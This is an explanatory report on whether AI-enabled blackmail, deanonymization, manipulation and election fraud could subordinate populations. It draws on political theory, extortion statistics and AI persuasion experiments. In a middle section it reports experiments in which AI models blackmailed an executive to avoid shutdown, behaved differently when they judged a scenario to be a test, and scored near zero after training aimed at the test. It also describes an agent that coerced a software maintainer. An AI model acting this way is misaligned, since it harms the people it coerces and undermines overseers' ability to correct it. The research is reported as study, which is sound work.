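# Can AI-driven blackmail, manipulation and electronic voting fraud be used to subordinate populations?

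## What would it mean for AI to subordinate a population?

Researchers in political science, computer security and catastrophic risk study whether artificial intelligence (AI) could help someone control a population through blackmail, manipulation, or fraud in elections that use electronic equipment. Those in control might be a government already in office, a faction trying to gain office, or a foreign state.

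Subordination is stronger than influence. A population is subordinate when someone has lasting control over it and its members can no longer remove that ruler or refuse the ruler's demands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) describes a related idea, domination, as a kind of unconstrained and unjust power over others. Neorepublicans, who treat domination as the opposite of freedom, hold that merely having such power is enough to dominate. A slave owner who leaves enslaved people alone still dominates them, because the owner could interfere at any time. By the same reasoning, even a government that behaves mildly is a tyranny unless its citizens have the power to control it.

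Winning one election unfairly doesn't meet that standard. Suppose a party wins a national election by fraud, governs badly for four years, then loses the next election and leaves. It has wronged every voter and may have done serious damage, but the voters kept the means to remove it. If the party had used those four years to take over the courts and the body that counts votes, the stolen election would have been a step toward subordination. Evidence that somebody could swing a close election therefore matters, but it falls far short of showing that they could keep control of a country.

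Citizens have power over a government, but most of the time they aren't organised to use it. The philosopher Thomas Simpson, whose work the encyclopedia entry discusses, calls them a "team" because they can act together without having agreed on anything in advance. Protesters may take to the streets after some provocation, for example, and a ruler is safe as long as citizens don't join together in this way.

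### Belief, fear and the count

Persuasion and manipulation affect what people believe, blackmail affects what they dare to do, and voting fraud changes what officials count.

Persuasion changes what people believe or do by giving them arguments, information or appeals. Manipulation does so by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement. Philosophers disagree about where manipulation begins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts into roughly three families, which treat it as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure. Each has awkward cases. For instance, if manipulation has to be hidden, nagging and guilt trips don't count, because people notice them. For political messages, trickery is usually the relevant kind. A chatbot persuades a voter if it gives them a true and relevant fact about a tax plan, but manipulates them if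 it makes the fact up. Both can produce the same change in a survey answer, so an experiment that measures only that change can't show whether people were persuaded or manipulated.

Coercion is getting someone to act by threatening them with bad consequences if they refuse. Blackmail is coercion by threatening to reveal something damaging, true or fabricated. It has long puzzled philosophers because the threatened act may be legitimate. Kiener, in *Coercion*, gives the case of someone who threatens to report another person's crimes unless that person enrols in a clinical trial. On one group of theories, reporting the crimes would be fine, and the wrong lies in tying the report to the demand. According to Kiener, most theorists think coercion has happened only if the victim gives in, while others count the threat itself. On either view, counting the threats sent does not measure how many people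 are controlled.

Fraud needs neither belief nor fear. It can work on a population that is unconvinced and unafraid, provided enough people accept the announced result.

### How electronic equipment casts and counts votes

"Electronic voting" covers several different arrangements. In the simplest, voters fill in a paper ballot by hand and feed it into an optical scanner, which reads the marks and adds them to a running total. Many scanners also store a cast-vote record, which lists the choices on each ballot without the voter's name. The paper drops into a locked box, and people can count it again later.

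A ballot-marking device adds a touchscreen to the start of that process. The voter makes selections on the screen, the machine prints them, and a scanner counts the printout. These devices help voters who can't mark paper by hand, and some places provide them to everyone. Some models print a barcode beside the readable text, and the scanner may count votes from the barcode, which voters can't check by eye.

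On other machines, the voter presses a button or touches a screen instead of marking a paper ballot, and the machine stores the vote in its memory. Some models also print a slip for the voter to check. Without a slip, the memory is the only record, so a recount just retrieves the same total from the same machine.

With internet voting, the voter's phone or computer sends the ballot over a public network to a server. That makes the device part of the voting system, even though election officials don't control it. Estonia has offered internet voting since 2005.

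All of these usually rely on a central computer, which officials use to lay out the ballots before the vote and add up the totals afterwards, so even a place that votes entirely on hand-marked paper may depend on software on election night. A weakness in any of this equipment shows that a false count is possible, but showing that somebody has used the weakness requires separate evidence.

### Why a hated government can look popular

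Fear affects a population partly through what people see each other do. Preference falsification means hiding one's real views in public for fear of the consequences. Kuran (1989) used it in *Sparks and prairie fires* to explain why revolutions take everyone by surprise.

In Kuran's model each person has a private preference, which is the position he or she would take in a secret ballot, and a public one. Write x for how far someone privately favours the opposition, from 0 to 1, and S for the share of society, weighted by influence, that the person expects to side with the opposition openly. Then:

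- siding with the government is worth f(1 − S) + N(1 − x)
- siding with the opposition is worth F(S) + N(x)

The functions f and F are the social rewards each camp can offer, and they grow with the size of the camp. N is the comfort of honesty, which is greatest when a person's public view matches their private one. People speak out once the second sum is larger than the first, and as S rises, people with milder objections do so too. Kuran deliberately left out any benefit from changing the government, since one person's stand hardly affects whether that happens.

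The sociologist Mark Granovetter analysed this sort of tipping in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). He defined a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must act before that person will.

Suppose ten people are in a town square, and all of them would vote against the government in a secret ballot. The first will shout no matter what. The second will shout once one person has, the third once two have, and so on up to the tenth, who waits for nine. Soon all ten are shouting. If the second person were slightly more frightened and waited for two others instead of one, the first would shout and nobody would follow, even though all ten would still vote against the government. Each of the nine silent people could reasonably think the other eight were content.

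Blackmail could add the extra fear. Propaganda could make the opposition look smaller than it is, which in Kuran's terms lowers S without changing anyone's x. A false count would hide the ten-to-nil result, the one public signal that doesn't depend on anyone's courage, as long as the ballot is secret. Ordinary people can do some of this for the ruler too. The Czech writer Václav Havel described a grocer in communist Czechoslovakia who puts the regime's slogans in his shop window, and each such display gives the neighbours another reason to keep quiet.

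*Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025) uses a mathematical model to study a related trade-off between expressing a desired amount of dissent and avoiding punishment. Much depends on people's "boldness", their willingness to speak despite the threat. The authority gains control quickly when people censor themselves before it has punished anyone. Persistent dissent early on may deter it from harsher policies. These results come from equations, and finding out how bold any actual population is would require other methods.

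In September 1977, sixteen months before the Iranian monarchy fell, a CIA study judged the Shah's position to be very secure. The following spring Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the opposition from exile, was privately telling associates that the Shah would manage to suppress the unrest. Kuran takes surprises like this as a sign that people had been hiding their opposition. The evidence is indirect, since a rapid and genuine change of mind across the country would have surprised the CIA just as much. But if Kuran is even roughly right, outward obedience is a poor guide to how long a regime will last, and the regime itself may not know how secure it is.

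### The worry about AI

Early writing on AI risk mentioned blackmail, manipulation and voting fraud only in passing. *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2018) catalogues several dozen scenarios of AI-driven catastrophe. It has one sentence on computer viruses manipulating people through blackmail, with an episode of the television drama *Black Mirror* as the example. Elsewhere it cites cyber warfare around the 2016 US election, but the concern there is civil war and instability. Another entry, on "computer totalitarianism", deals with obedience and describes a global surveillance system that works like an Orwellian world government. The paper also suggests that AI could strengthen the secret service of a nuclear superpower, which already has plenty of information and money.

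Five years later, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) argued in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* that persuasive AI, together with surveillance and autonomous weapons, could let a small group "lock in" its control over society, perhaps permanently. They wrote the paper for a wide audience and included illustrative stories. They supported this claim by reasoning about what could happen, not with measurements.

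On this account, AI would mainly add labour. AI systems can write personalised messages without a human author, they don't get tired, and one system could deal with millions of people at once. A chatbot that a lonely user trusts, or one with access to somebody's email, could also tailor its messages using far more knowledge of its reader than a leaflet writer has. A regime could use AI to watch and act on a whole population without enlisting millions of citizens to do the work.

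That last point is probably the most important, because accomplices are a weakness. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, a profile from a careers advice organisation, notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that running Amazon takes 1.5 million. Whoever leads an undertaking of that size has to convince those people that it is good, or at least acceptable. Some may refuse to take part or tell others about it. AI workers might do neither if the people in charge had built them to be loyal.

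80,000 Hours lists several forces that work against subordination. Competition could give many people equally capable models, and AI might make governments more transparent or direct democracy more practical. Journalists, opposition parties and election officials can also use cheap AI labour. How much AI helps a would-be ruler depends on whether the ruler has much better AI than everyone else, which the technology does not guarantee.

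Some authors describe a route to subordination that needs no blackmail or fraud. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that as AI replaces human labour and thought, it can weaken the control that people exercise by voting and by choosing what to buy. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, holds a similar view. As Zershaaneh Qureshi summarises it, the important question might become whether elections still matter at all, whoever wins them. A population in that position would be subordinate even if every vote were free and every count honest. A population that had lost its government to an AI-enabled coup would also be subordinate. These dangers would remain even if blackmail, manipulation and fraud turned out to be weak tools.

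### Four tests

Evidence that AI can write a convincing lie does not show that it can control a country. Four tests help distinguish these claims: how many people a method can reach, what it costs, whether anyone can detect it, and whether its effect lasts. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) gives some support to the first three. It argues that AI systems do not originate authoritarian practices, but can extend their reach, reduce their cost and obscure who is accountable for them.

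Reach has to be measured by the number of people affected. A million unread posts therefore have no reach, but a false count in one district that decides a national election reaches everyone the new government rules. The resources required include money, labour and accomplices, and AI doesn't reduce the need for all of them equally. It can write a threatening letter or a political argument with very little money or labour, but carrying out the threat or getting somebody to read the argument takes further resources.

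Blackmail, deception and electoral fraud differ considerably in how they are detected. Blackmail works only if the victim knows about the threat, so the blackmailer relies on the victim's silence. Deception generally fails on anyone who spots it, though it may keep working on everyone else. Electoral fraud has to escape detection by the losing side, which has a strong reason to look for it.

Early writers disagreed about whether such control would last. Hendrycks and colleagues pointed out that dictatorships have often fallen at vulnerable moments, such as the death of the dictator, and argued that AI could keep a regime in power through such moments because it is hard to "kill". Turchin and Denkenberger thought that a dictatorship built on such systems would be fragile and might collapse completely, as extremely complex societies often do. Both views are conjectures. It is easier to judge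 how long the effects of each separate method would last. A change of opinion that fades within weeks could still decide an election if it came just before the vote, but controlling a population that way would mean producing the change again and again for years, and people would have time to notice.

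## How can personal data be turned into blackmail?

Blackmailers threaten people one at a time, so blackmail could help to control a population only if someone could easily find damaging material on a great many people, or if a small number of victims held enough power. AI mostly reduces the work involved. It can do reading, matching and writing that used to take an investigator hours, and it can fabricate the damaging material.

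### Data that people sell, leak and post

Data brokers gather information about people from phone apps, shops, public records and one another, and sell it, mainly to advertisers. An app's location history may not include a name, but it shows where the phone is each night, which can identify its owner. In 2021 The Pillar, a Catholic news site, used commercially available app data to link a senior official of the US bishops' conference to a gay dating app, and the official resigned before the story ran. Someone else could have used the same data for blackmail. In a report declassified in 2023, advisers to the US Director of National Intelligence warned that data on open sale could make blackmail easier, and said that US agencies were buying it too.

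Leaks can be worse because they include information no broker would openly sell. In 2020, a hacker who had stolen the records of Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy company with about 33,000 patients, first tried to extort the company and then emailed its patients individually. The emails demanded €200 in bitcoin, rising to €500, to keep each patient's therapy notes private. The hacker could do this with a mailing list and an email template, without AI.

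People also post personal information themselves, often under a made-up name. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites older findings that a zip code, birth date and gender together single out 87% of Americans, and that four points in place and time single out 95% of the people in a set of mobile phone records. But those methods need structured data. To identify someone from ten years of forum comments about work, pets and a bad knee, somebody had to read them, and hardly anyone was worth the effort. Such posts were therefore safer than the older findings might suggest.

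### What a language model can infer

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, can infer private traits from ordinary text. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) was the first broad study of how well they do this. It tested them on 520 Reddit profiles that people had labelled by hand with eight traits, including age, income, relationship status and place of birth. GPT-4's first guess was right 84.6% of the time across all the traits, according to a survey of the field, *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023). That average covers both easy and hard traits, since a random guess would be right about half the time for sex but almost never for birthplace. The survey also notes that people could make the same inferences, so the model's advantage was speed. *Beyond Memorization* found that anonymising the text beforehand did not protect people effectively.

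A blackmailer has to reach a particular person, and knowing that an account belongs to a married nurse in her forties only narrows the possibilities. Lermen and colleagues tested whether an LLM agent with web search could identify the people behind online accounts. They took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their own LinkedIn pages, and removed the links, names and other direct identifiers. The agent named 226 of them correctly (67%), named the wrong person 25 times, and mostly declined to guess in the remaining cases. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

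Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that these people were easier to find than most, since someone who links a forum account to a CV isn't trying to stay anonymous. Of two smaller sets of Reddit users, the agent found between 25% and 52%, and between 72% and 90% of the names it gave were right. The only people in the study who had been promised some privacy were scientists whose interviews about AI had been published by Anthropic with details removed. As far as the researchers could judge by hand, the agent correctly named 9 of the 33 scientists it tried and gave names that didn't fit for 2 others.

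In the Hacker News test, the agent accused the wrong person about 7% of the time, but the share of names that are wrong could be much higher with ordinary accounts. If the agent still accused the wrong person 7% of the time but correctly identified only 15% of the accounts' owners, about one in three of the names it gave would be wrong. A criminal who sends thousands of threats can tolerate that error rate, but a government trying to punish its anonymous critics would also punish many people who had said nothing. That might frighten everyone, or it might teach them that keeping quiet doesn't protect them.

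A second set of experiments used a fixed pool of candidates, which let the researchers require much higher confidence. At a setting where 99% of its matches were correct, their LLM system linked 45.1% of Hacker News accounts to the right LinkedIn profile, compared with 0.1% for an adaptation of the older method. On a harder task, matching the same person's accounts across Reddit film communities, it linked 2.8%. So someone who keeps two accounts on different subjects is still fairly well protected, at least from this system.

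The agent produces the name of an account's owner. The name gives a blackmailer leverage only if the account contains something the owner wants to hide, and most accounts probably don't. But finding out who wrote a particular post about an affair, an illegal abortion or the president costs only a few dollars.

### AI-assisted extortion so far

The most detailed known case is in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025), a report by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. A criminal used Claude Code, a tool that lets the model do programming work by itself, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services, and government and religious bodies. The criminal then threatened to publish the data. Claude helped break into networks, selected which files to take, analysed the victims' finances to set the ransom, and wrote a tailored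 ransom note for each victim. The Japan Times (2025) reported demands of $75,000 to $500,000, and Anthropic says some were higher.

Anthropic thinks the work would otherwise have needed a team, so the model seems to have replaced human accomplices. But the demands were for money from organisations, which may not have paid. Anthropic also detected the activity, banned the accounts, built an automated screening tool for similar activity and passed technical details to the authorities. A criminal who runs a downloaded model on private hardware doesn't risk being detected by the model's provider in this way.

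The largest official count of threats against individuals covers sextortion, which means threatening to publish sexual images of someone unless they pay or send more. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records more than 75,000 submissions about it in a single year. People in their twenties made about 22,000 of them, and people under 20 made another 11,000. The average loss was about $115 for people under 20 and about $2,400 for people over 60. These losses reflect only part of the harm, because offenders often want more images from children instead of money.

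Only about 2% of extortion complaints of all kinds mentioned AI (1,764 of 89,129), and they accounted for $2.9 million of the $122.5 million in losses. Investment fraud complaints that mentioned AI involved $632 million in losses, so criminals with AI tools seem to have profited far more from deceiving people than from threatening them.

The figure for AI extortion is probably too low, because people can report AI only if they recognise it, and the FBI suspects that many victims of investment scams don't. The undercount should be smaller for extortion with fake pictures, because victims know they never posed for them, but they can't tell whether a chatbot wrote the message that came with the picture. Even if the true number were ten times higher, four fifths of extortion complaints would still not involve AI.

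British figures on children show a similar pattern, though they are rising fast. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse images, runs the Report Remove helpline with the counselling service Childline. Under-18s use it to report sexual images of themselves. According to the IWF's *Analysis of Report Remove*, 394 (34%) of the 1,175 actionable reports in 2025 involved sextortion. The IWF's *'Sextortion' Reports Hit Record High Among UK Under 18s*, from October 2026, says reports had already passed the 2025 total and 95% involved boys.

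*Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (IWF, 2026) lists 420 reports to the helpline in the first half of 2026 in which the child believed at least some of the imagery was fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025. "Fake" here covers ordinary photo editing as well as AI.

Most sextortion probably still relies on the older method, in which a stranger poses as a girl and persuades a boy to send a real picture. The sex of the victims suggests that AI fakes aren't behind most cases. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF found 6,310 AI-made abuse images in the first half of 2026, and that girls appeared in 98% of those where analysts recorded age and sex. Sextortion victims are nearly all boys, and we would expect more girls among them if most cases involved fakes. The comparison is rough because the images came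 from across the internet rather than from the helpline.

Iraq may be a better guide to what fakes can do. *The new blackmail in Iraq* (Shafaq News, 2025) reports that in 2024 Iraqis made over 13,000 complaints to the interior ministry about online blackmail or harassment. Many of these concerned material that someone had doctored or made up. In 2025 a Baghdad court sentenced a man to six years in prison for threatening to publish AI-made images of a young woman. Another woman, blackmailed with fake pictures, told Shafaq News, "Even if the pictures were false, people would believe them." Where a family's honour depends on how its women behave, a rumour can lead to isolation or violence, and the family may act before anyone can show that the images are fake.

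Many of the Iraqi victims left social media altogether, and some lost access to school or work when their families reacted. Nobody had demanded that they stop taking part in public life. If many women withdraw because any photograph of them could be used against them, women will have less say in public life, even if nobody planned it. The complaints don't show how many women have withdrawn.

### Models that blackmailed on their own

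In all these cases a person made the threat, but in experiments Anthropic published in June 2025, an AI model did. The paper, *Agentic misalignment*, describes a fictional company where a model called Alex reads all the email and can send messages without approval. From the emails, the model learns that an executive named Kyle is having an affair and that he plans to shut it down that afternoon and replace it. The researchers ruled out other ways to prevent the shutdown. For example, colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, and the chief executive could not be reached.

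The experiment tested 16 models from several developers, 100 times each. In one version, the model also had the goal of serving American interests, which its replacement wouldn't share. In another, it had no assigned goal and the replacement was better at the job. The table gives the blackmail rates for some of the models.

| Model | Replacement and conflicting goal | Replacement only |
|---|---|---|
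| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% |

When the models faced neither a threat of replacement nor a conflict over goals, none of them blackmailed Kyle, although they all still had the emails about the affair. Telling Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage reduced its blackmail rate from 96% to 37% but did not eliminate it.

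The scenario was staged, and the researchers had repeatedly rewritten the prompts to make two of their own models misbehave more often, so the rates don't estimate how often a model would do this in actual use. The models may also have treated the scenario as a possible test. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to first consider whether it was being tested, it blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was in an evaluation. This difference may mean that the test understates the problem, although Anthropic acknowledges that what a model writes about its beliefs may not reflect what drives its behaviour.

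Newer models do far better on this test. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, from May 2026, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero for blackmail. *From 8B to Frontier*, which retested 22 models from nine developers, found that OpenAI and Anthropic had largely fixed the behaviour in their latest models.

A zero on a famous test could just mean that a company has trained for the test. Anthropic found that this worry was partly justified. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got close to zero after training on scenarios that resembled the test, but it misbehaved much more often than later models in unfamiliar situations. Training on quite different material, in which the model advises a user facing an ethical dilemma, worked as well on the test and seemed to carry over better to other situations. The company still says its checks can't rule out a model choosing to do something catastrophic.

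One case also comes from outside the laboratory. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes how a volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a widely used free software package, rejected a code contribution from an autonomous AI agent. The agent then published a personal attack on him to coerce him into changing his mind. This wasn't quite blackmail, because the agent published the attack rather than threatening to publish it. But it was coercion of a real person, and in 2025 Anthropic had known of no real case of this kind.

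Although none of these models tried to rule anyone, they matter here mainly because a ruler who used AI agents to run a blackmail operation would give them the same access to secrets that the experiments gave Alex. The ruler would then depend on agents that had learned to use secrets as leverage, and that could use the ruler's own secrets in the same way.

### From many victims to a population

Suppose somebody did have damaging material on a million people. Would they control a million people?

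Personal data can be used for blackmail only if its subject fears exposure, which depends on who would care. A photograph that would ruin a teacher in one town would interest no one in another. The subject must also believe the threat, so the blackmailer must be able to publish the material, seem willing to do so, and be able to reach an audience that would accept it as real.

The victim must also believe that paying will keep the material private. Vastaamo's patients had reason to doubt this, since the whole database had already appeared online when the emails reached them. Fakes give victims even less reason to pay. Someone who pays to suppress a real photograph can hope that there is only one copy. Whoever made a fake can make another in a minute, so paying gives almost no protection, and a victim who realises this may as well refuse. Many will pay anyway because they are frightened, ashamed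 or still teenagers. But ruling people requires them to obey for years, not just make one payment in a panic.

Money is also a more convenient demand than political obedience, because the blackmailer can easily check that it has arrived. A blackmailer can see whether someone has resigned or deleted a post, but not how they voted if the ballot is secret. Monitoring a million victims for compliance would require the resources of a surveillance state, which a criminal with a chatbot doesn't have.

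Blackmail is also harder to keep secret when there are more victims. If each victim independently has a probability p of going to the police or the press, the chance that all n of them keep quiet is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is one in a hundred, an assumption that favors the blackmailer, that chance is about 84% with 17 victims, 37% with 100, and one in 23,000 with 1,000. In the Vastaamo case, more than 20,000 people went to the police, and in 2024 a Finnish court sentenced a man to over six years in prison.

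Exposing a blackmail scheme doesn't always stop it. Sextortion is widely known and tens of thousands of people report it each year, but it continues because the offenders are often abroad and hard to identify. Exposure does show victims that they aren't alone, and someone who learns that thousands of others received the same email has much less reason to obey it. A government that controls the police and the press could also survive exposure, but if it can threaten people openly, it has little need for their secrets.

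### When real evidence looks fake

Fakes that are easy to make give the guilty a new defence, which the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named the "liar's dividend". Once the public knows that convincing fakes exist, someone caught on a real recording can claim that it is fake. If everyone could do that successfully, blackmail with images would stop working, whether the images were real or not.

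In *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested whether politicians can win back support by dismissing real scandals as misinformation. In survey experiments, more than 15,000 American adults read or watched a report of a real scandal, and some then saw the politician's denial. The denial won back some support when the scandal was reported in text, but generally not when it was shown on video. The experiments predate today's video generators, so viewers may well be more willing to doubt a video now.

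Even a strong liar's dividend wouldn't help everybody equally. A politician has a press office and supporters who want to believe a denial, whereas the woman in Baghdad expected to lose even though the truth was on her side. Widespread doubt could therefore help powerful people dismiss real evidence without protecting ordinary people from fabrications. It would also make blackmail less useful against officials, whom a would-be ruler most needs to control.

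### A few people in the right posts

Controlling a population may not require threatening most of it, although the case against mass blackmail assumes that it does. In Granovetter's threshold model, frightening one early protester can keep everyone else at home. Decisions in a country's institutions also often depend on a small number of votes or signatures.

Events in Peru in 2000 came close to showing how personal data can be turned into blackmail. President Alberto Fujimori's party won 52 of the 120 seats in Congress that April, nine short of a majority, but it had a majority by the time the new Congress met. His intelligence chief, Vladimiro Montesinos, had been paying opposition members to switch sides. He had paid judges and the owners of television channels in much the same way for years, and he filmed many of the meetings. The payments were bribes, but the tapes made it dangerous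 for anyone who had taken the money to turn against him. For a time, a few dozen compromised people did more to keep the government in power than threats to ordinary Peruvians could have.

An archive of secrets is also dangerous to whoever keeps it, and Montesinos's tapes brought down Fujimori's government. In September 2000 a television channel broadcast one that showed Montesinos handing cash to a congressman. About ten weeks later, Fujimori was in Japan and Congress had removed him from office.

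Russians call such material *kompromat*, and a well-known Russian case shows that blackmail can succeed with its victim and still fall short when a separate body can protect him. Early in 1999 the prosecutor general, Yury Skuratov, was investigating corruption around the Kremlin. Officials there confronted him with a video of a man who looked like him in bed with two women, and he offered his resignation. The upper house of parliament had to approve it and refused. State television broadcast the tape that night. Skuratov disputed it, but Vladimir Putin, who then ran the security service, publicly vouched that the man was Skuratov. The upper house voted twice more that year to keep him, and only let him go in 2000, after Putin had taken over as president. The previous president had already suspended him, though, so the investigation suffered anyway.

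AI would probably not make blackmail much easier for a secret service, which has always had enough officers to follow a few dozen judges and legislators. It could help more with searching a huge stolen archive for an embarrassing email, and it may help outsiders most. In the Anthropic case, a single criminal broke into 17 organisations, including parts of government, and stole personal data. The criminal wanted money, but someone with the same access could demand a committee vote or a court ruling. No published case shows that anyone has yet done so with AI.

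### Making the threat worth less

Limits on data brokers can reduce the personal data available to blackmailers. Since 2024, a US federal law has barred brokers from selling sensitive data about Americans to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or to companies that those countries control, but it still lets them sell to domestic buyers. California's Delete Act goes further by letting residents tell every registered broker to delete their data with a single request. Brokers had to start acting on those requests in August 2026. Neither law can recover data that has already been stolen, and neither covers what people post. Lermen and colleagues point out that the only reliable protection for supposedly anonymous datasets has been not to release them, but that is impractical for a forum made up of people's posts.

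Other laws deal with the images. The US Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of a person without consent, including AI-made ones. It also makes it a crime to threaten to publish them, which applies directly to blackmail. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Civil liberties groups object that platforms rushing to comply will also remove lawful material, and that people could file false requests to silence critics. In the European Union, a ban on AI "nudification" apps began to apply in December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). That should remove the easiest tools from app stores, though people can still run image generators they have already downloaded.

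A country can punish the threat itself without a new law. Iraq has no law on AI-made images, but the Baghdad judges convicted under the penal code's article on threats. The harder problem is that victims have to come forward, and many in Iraq don't because they fear stigma or retaliation.

Victims most need to hear quickly that the blackmailer's power is limited. Children can report an image to the Report Remove helpline. If it meets the legal definition of child sexual abuse material, the IWF works to have it taken down, and can also give platforms a digital fingerprint of the file so that they block it before anyone posts it. The threat to publish then loses much of its force. Some children's reports don't meet that definition. Of the 1,894 reports the helpline received in 2025, 1,175 did, according to CARE's *Children report record numbers of online sextortion attempts* (2026). Adults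 can use a similar service, StopNCII, which makes the fingerprint on the victim's device so that the picture never has to leave it. Victims need a copy of the image to make a fingerprint, so they can't do this if the blackmailer has only described a fake or hasn't made it yet.

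## How persuasive is AI in conversation?

Unlike blackmail, persuasion can work on people who have nothing to hide. Researchers can also study it directly, because arguing with willing adults about a subject like tax policy does little harm. Since 2024, they have measured AI persuasion in experiments with tens of thousands of people.

### The standard experiment

In most of these experiments, participants first rate how strongly they agree with a political statement on a scale from 0 to 100. They usually come from a website that pays people to take surveys. They are then randomly assigned to a treatment group or a control group. People in the treatment group have a typed conversation with a chatbot instructed to argue for one side, while those in the control group usually chat with a bot about something non-political. Afterwards everyone rates the statement again.

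The persuasive effect is the average final rating in the treatment group minus the average final rating in the control group. If the two averages are 58 and 50, the effect is 8 percentage points. The control group is needed because people may give a different answer the second time for reasons unrelated to the argument. Random assignment means those reasons should affect both groups equally.

When an experiment measures opinions on a numerical scale, an effect of 8 points is an average change. Everyone might have moved by 8 points, or one person in ten might have moved by 80 while the rest didn't move, so the figure doesn't show how many people changed sides. Other experiments count the people who support a policy, and in those an effect of 8 points means eight more supporters in every hundred people. The two kinds of figure aren't comparable, though they can look alike in a headline.

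### What makes one chatbot more persuasive than another

In the largest set of experiments, UK adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*). The preprint reports 76,977 participants. *Science* published the study in December 2025 and issued a correction on the sample size in February 2026. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but on average they stayed for seven, or about nine minutes. A conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points on average across all the versions the researchers tried.

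Larger models tended to be more persuasive, with a gain of about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used for training. One worry is that whoever owns the biggest computers will therefore have the most persuasive AI. But the link was clear only among models that the researchers had put through identical post-training, the further training a model gets after learning from a huge collection of text. Among commercial models, which each company post-trains in its own way, the researchers found no reliable link. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, thought to be the same size and dated seven months apart, differed by 3.5 points, more than the researchers would expect to gain from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

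The researchers also tried post-training aimed at persuasion. They trained a second model on some 56,000 earlier conversations to predict which reply would move a listener most. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least a dozen replies and the second model picked one. This added 2.3 points to the open models, which anyone can download, but only about 0.6 to the commercial ones. A small version of Meta's Llama rose from roughly 6 points to 9, level with the older and far larger GPT-4o. A government would therefore struggle to keep persuasive AI to itself, because its opponents could get much of the same power from a free model. For the same reason, a company's safeguards on its best model won't stop people who can use a free one instead.

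Models were also more persuasive when told to focus on facts and evidence. The effect was 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when they were simply told to be as persuasive as they could. Some techniques that political psychologists regard highly did worse than this general instruction, including moral reframing, which recasts an argument in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader listens without judging and swaps personal stories.

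The researchers estimated that a chatbot with every setting chosen for maximum persuasion would move opinion by 15.9 points on average and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed, which are large effects for a short conversation.

### Against debaters, canvassers and advertisements

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader on the same UK policy questions. This comparison can show whether a person would have argued just as well, which a control group that hears no argument can't. Nobody told the listeners whether they were typing to a person or a machine.

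| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary survey participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the policy positions themselves, had about eight hours of paid research time, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Among listeners who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to the different groups of humans.

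The researchers then invited the debaters back and gave 43 of them a coaching tool. It let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how much each of their conversations had changed the listener's view, and read what the AI would have written in their place. After two four-hour sessions, they made more factual claims per conversation. Their persuasive effect rose by only about one point, which could be chance, and AI still led by 4.1 points.

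That lead disappeared when the researchers made the AI write at about the debaters' length and speed, and it only matched the coached debaters. Normally it answered in under a second with about 294 words, whereas a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. The model's advantage therefore seems to come from how much it can write while the listener is still there, rather than from a deeper understanding of what persuades people.

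The rules of the contest probably added to the AI's advantage. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text, which also stopped the debaters from using prepared paragraphs. All the conversations were in writing and between strangers, so the experiment did not test the effect of a canvasser's face and voice, or of a relationship with a friend or doctor.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models from four companies in two experiments with 19,145 participants, and concluded that the models outperform standard campaign advertisements. On whether immigrants in the US illegally should qualify for cheaper in-state college tuition, a conversation with a chatbot raised the share of supporters by 20.3 points and a campaign video raised it by 13.5. On a $15 minimum wage, a conversation raised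 the share of opponents by 13.6 points and a video raised it by 5.9.

The second comparison is weaker than the first. A technical fault showed participants a blank page instead of the minimum-wage video, so Chen and colleagues used a figure from an earlier study and adjusted it for differences between the two groups. Only four of the models were tested alongside a working advertisement, and the three newest were not among them. The videos also lasted a minute at most, while a typical conversation ran to seven exchanges and more than 600 words from the chatbot, so video may well have been more persuasive per minute.

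### Candidates people already know

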